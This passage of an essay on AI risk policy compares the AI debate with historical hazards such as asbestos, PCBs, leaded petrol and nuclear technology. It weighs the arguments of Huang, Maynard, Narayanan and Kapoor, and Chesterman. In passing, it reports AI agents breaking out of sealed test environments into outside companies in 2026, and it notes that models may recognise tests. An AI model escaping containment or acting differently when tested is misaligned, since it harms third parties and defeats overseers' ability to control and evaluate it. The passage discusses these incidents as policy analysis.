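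The comparison with chips is less convincing. A chip designer can check every circuit against exact rules, such as that two plus two must equal four. Nobody has written such an exact description of how a model should behave in every conversation. Huang's rule also concerns release, whereas the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Although he would shut down a laboratory that can't contain its models, he opposed new laws specific to AI and said that market forces were enough to restrain the companies. Lawsuits eventually punished asbestos companies, but by then most of the victims were already ill.

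Huang found it absurd that companies should need an exemption from competition law to slow down. Any company can delay its own product without one, but agreeing to slow down together carries legal risk. Tom's Hardware reports that several AI companies now face an antitrust lawsuit over their plans to do so.

Huang's own forecast is no more scientific than those he attacked. He dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes the collapse of society, which Hinton himself had called a "wild guess". Yet Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Only weeks earlier, he had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He accused AI leaders of warning for "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*), but he had an obvious interest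 too, since slower AI development could sharply reduce demand for Nvidia's chips (Wong, *Unravelling the divide over AI's existential threat*).

### Applying *Late lessons* to AI

*Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026) compares Huang's view with the case histories in the European Environment Agency's two collections. It usefully distinguishes where those histories support Huang, where they count against him, and where they do not transfer to AI. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who has studied the risks of new technologies for about thirty years, had Anthropic's model Claude prepare the analyses and then reviewed them. They are therefore not simply his own opinion, and the model that wrote them belongs to a company Huang has criticised.

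The histories support him on the value of engineering. Asbestos dust was largely an engineering problem. By 1906 Auribault had designed equipment to catch the dust, but nobody made French factory owners install it.

The history of PCBs counts against Huang on containment. From the 1970s, governments tolerated these toxic oils, used in electrical equipment, as long as they stayed inside sealed systems. The oils leaked, or people dumped them, and the European Environment Agency advised regulators to consider how people actually use a product as well as how they are supposed to use it. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to stay inside a sealed environment. The agency's advice to keep regulators independent also applies to Huang's auditors. An auditor whom an AI company pays and can dismiss would be little more independent than the Bureau of Mines was when the Ethyl Corporation could approve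 its drafts.

Past cases are a weaker guide to AI where they rely on decades of observation. Asbestos was the same mineral in 1900 and 1960, but companies replace AI models every few months. A study of children who used a 2025 chatbot might appear in 2032, and the maker could truthfully reply that it had withdrawn that model years before. Asbestos companies gave much the same answer each time they improved the air in their factories, but AI companies can give it more often because they replace their models so quickly.

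Maynard's argument is about "orphan risks", dangers that organisations overlook because they don't fit their usual way of managing risk. In *Jensen Huang’s resignation as NVIDIA’s CEO reveals a very human vulnerability* (2026), he treats the upheaval at Nvidia as an example of the social and political trouble that engineers tend to leave out of their plans. One company's change of leadership is weak evidence about AI safety. The break-ins support his point better, because engineers can repair the fault that let Google's agents out, but people decided to say nothing about it for four months.

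### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful argument for calm than Huang's. Their 2025 essay distinguishes a model's abilities from the power people give it. Before it relies on a new model, a hospital runs trials, retrains staff and worries about lawsuits, and it often finds that the product is worse than advertised. The essay mentions a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Many people try AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 estimate that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in the United States.

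If they are right, Collingridge's dilemma is much milder for AI, because society will learn about the harms while it can still change course. They would put most safeguards where the harm occurs. A spam filter can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it, but the maker of a model often can't tell whether a customer wants an email for fraud or marketing. They also warn that confining AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

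Narayanan put his name to the *Science* proposals, which shows that someone can be calm about AI and still demand more evidence. But most late warnings in history have been about normal technologies. Asbestos spread gradually through ordinary businesses, and the slow spread protected no one because the harm took even longer to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that people will keep control over how much power they give AI. But the agents that broke into outside companies had more reach than anyone had meant to give them. It is still unclear whether that will become common.

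### The nuclear comparison

People who want a world authority for AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Some of the builders of both the atomic bomb and AI warned about the technology, and each feared that a rival would build it first. But the bomb was a government project, and President Truman could have stopped it with an order. Chesterman notes that a few private companies now decide what AI to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. He adds that governments still have strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. Private ownership, which AI companies share with DuPont, therefore makes control harder without ruling it out.

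A bigger difference is that an AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a country that gives some away has less. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, which very few factories can make, and the United States has restricted exports of the best ones to China since 2022. Chips can't be copied the way files can, but they are small enough to smuggle. According to TechSpot, Chinese customs officers have documented smugglers hiding them in a fake pregnant belly and among live lobsters, though Nvidia denied that this had happened to its products.

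Physicists could also calculate what an atomic bomb would do, as Frisch and Peierls did five years before Hiroshima. No comparable theory predicts what an AI model will be able to do, so the California report's remark about nuclear weapons can't settle the argument about AI.

Chesterman argues that big changes in international institutions require a crisis, just as it took Hiroshima to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. He cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action. Scientists largely agreed about the chemistry in that case, but he describes AI as moving fast with no consensus. In 2024 the United Nations counted seven countries that took part in all seven main international AI initiatives and about a hundred that took part in none.

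Nuclear power stations may be a better comparison for AI than bombs. Parson attributes their safety record to a small number of plants with competent operators, several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't become a disaster, and lessons learned from minor faults. He adds that hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle, because the danger was obvious. Advanced AI training also takes place at a few sites under skilled people. But AI companies missed or concealed some minor accidents for months, and their governments still argue about whether strict control is needed.

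### Cause by cause

| Cause of delay | Earlier cases | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow harm | Asbestos cancers took 20 to 40 years to appear | Undecided: break-ins came to light within months, but harm to skills or children could take years |
| No testing before sale | Asbestos went on sale untested, and leaded petrol with little testing | Unlike: developers test models, though tests miss rare faults and models may recognise them |
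| Sellers hold the evidence | True of asbestos, lead and tobacco | Like: companies run most of the tests, though some laws now require disclosure |
| Entrenchment | Whole industries and their customers depended on the product | Like for the industry; unlike for a single model, unless its weights are public |
| Vague definition | Inspectors could identify a mineral or chemical | Unlike, and harder: one name covers thousands of uses |
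| Weak legal powers | None over leaded petrol in 1925; strong over gene splicing and CFCs by 1976 | Like 1925 for the US federal government; the European Union and California have some powers |
| Many producers | Few makers helped with CFCs but not with lead | Undecided: few companies lead, but anyone can copy an open model |
| Rivalry | Fear of Germany, then of the Soviet Union, drove the atomic bomb | Like: companies and countries fear falling behind |
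| Dispute about the hazard | Physicists agreed about the bomb; ozone chemistry was largely settled before the treaty | Unlike those two: experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are possible |
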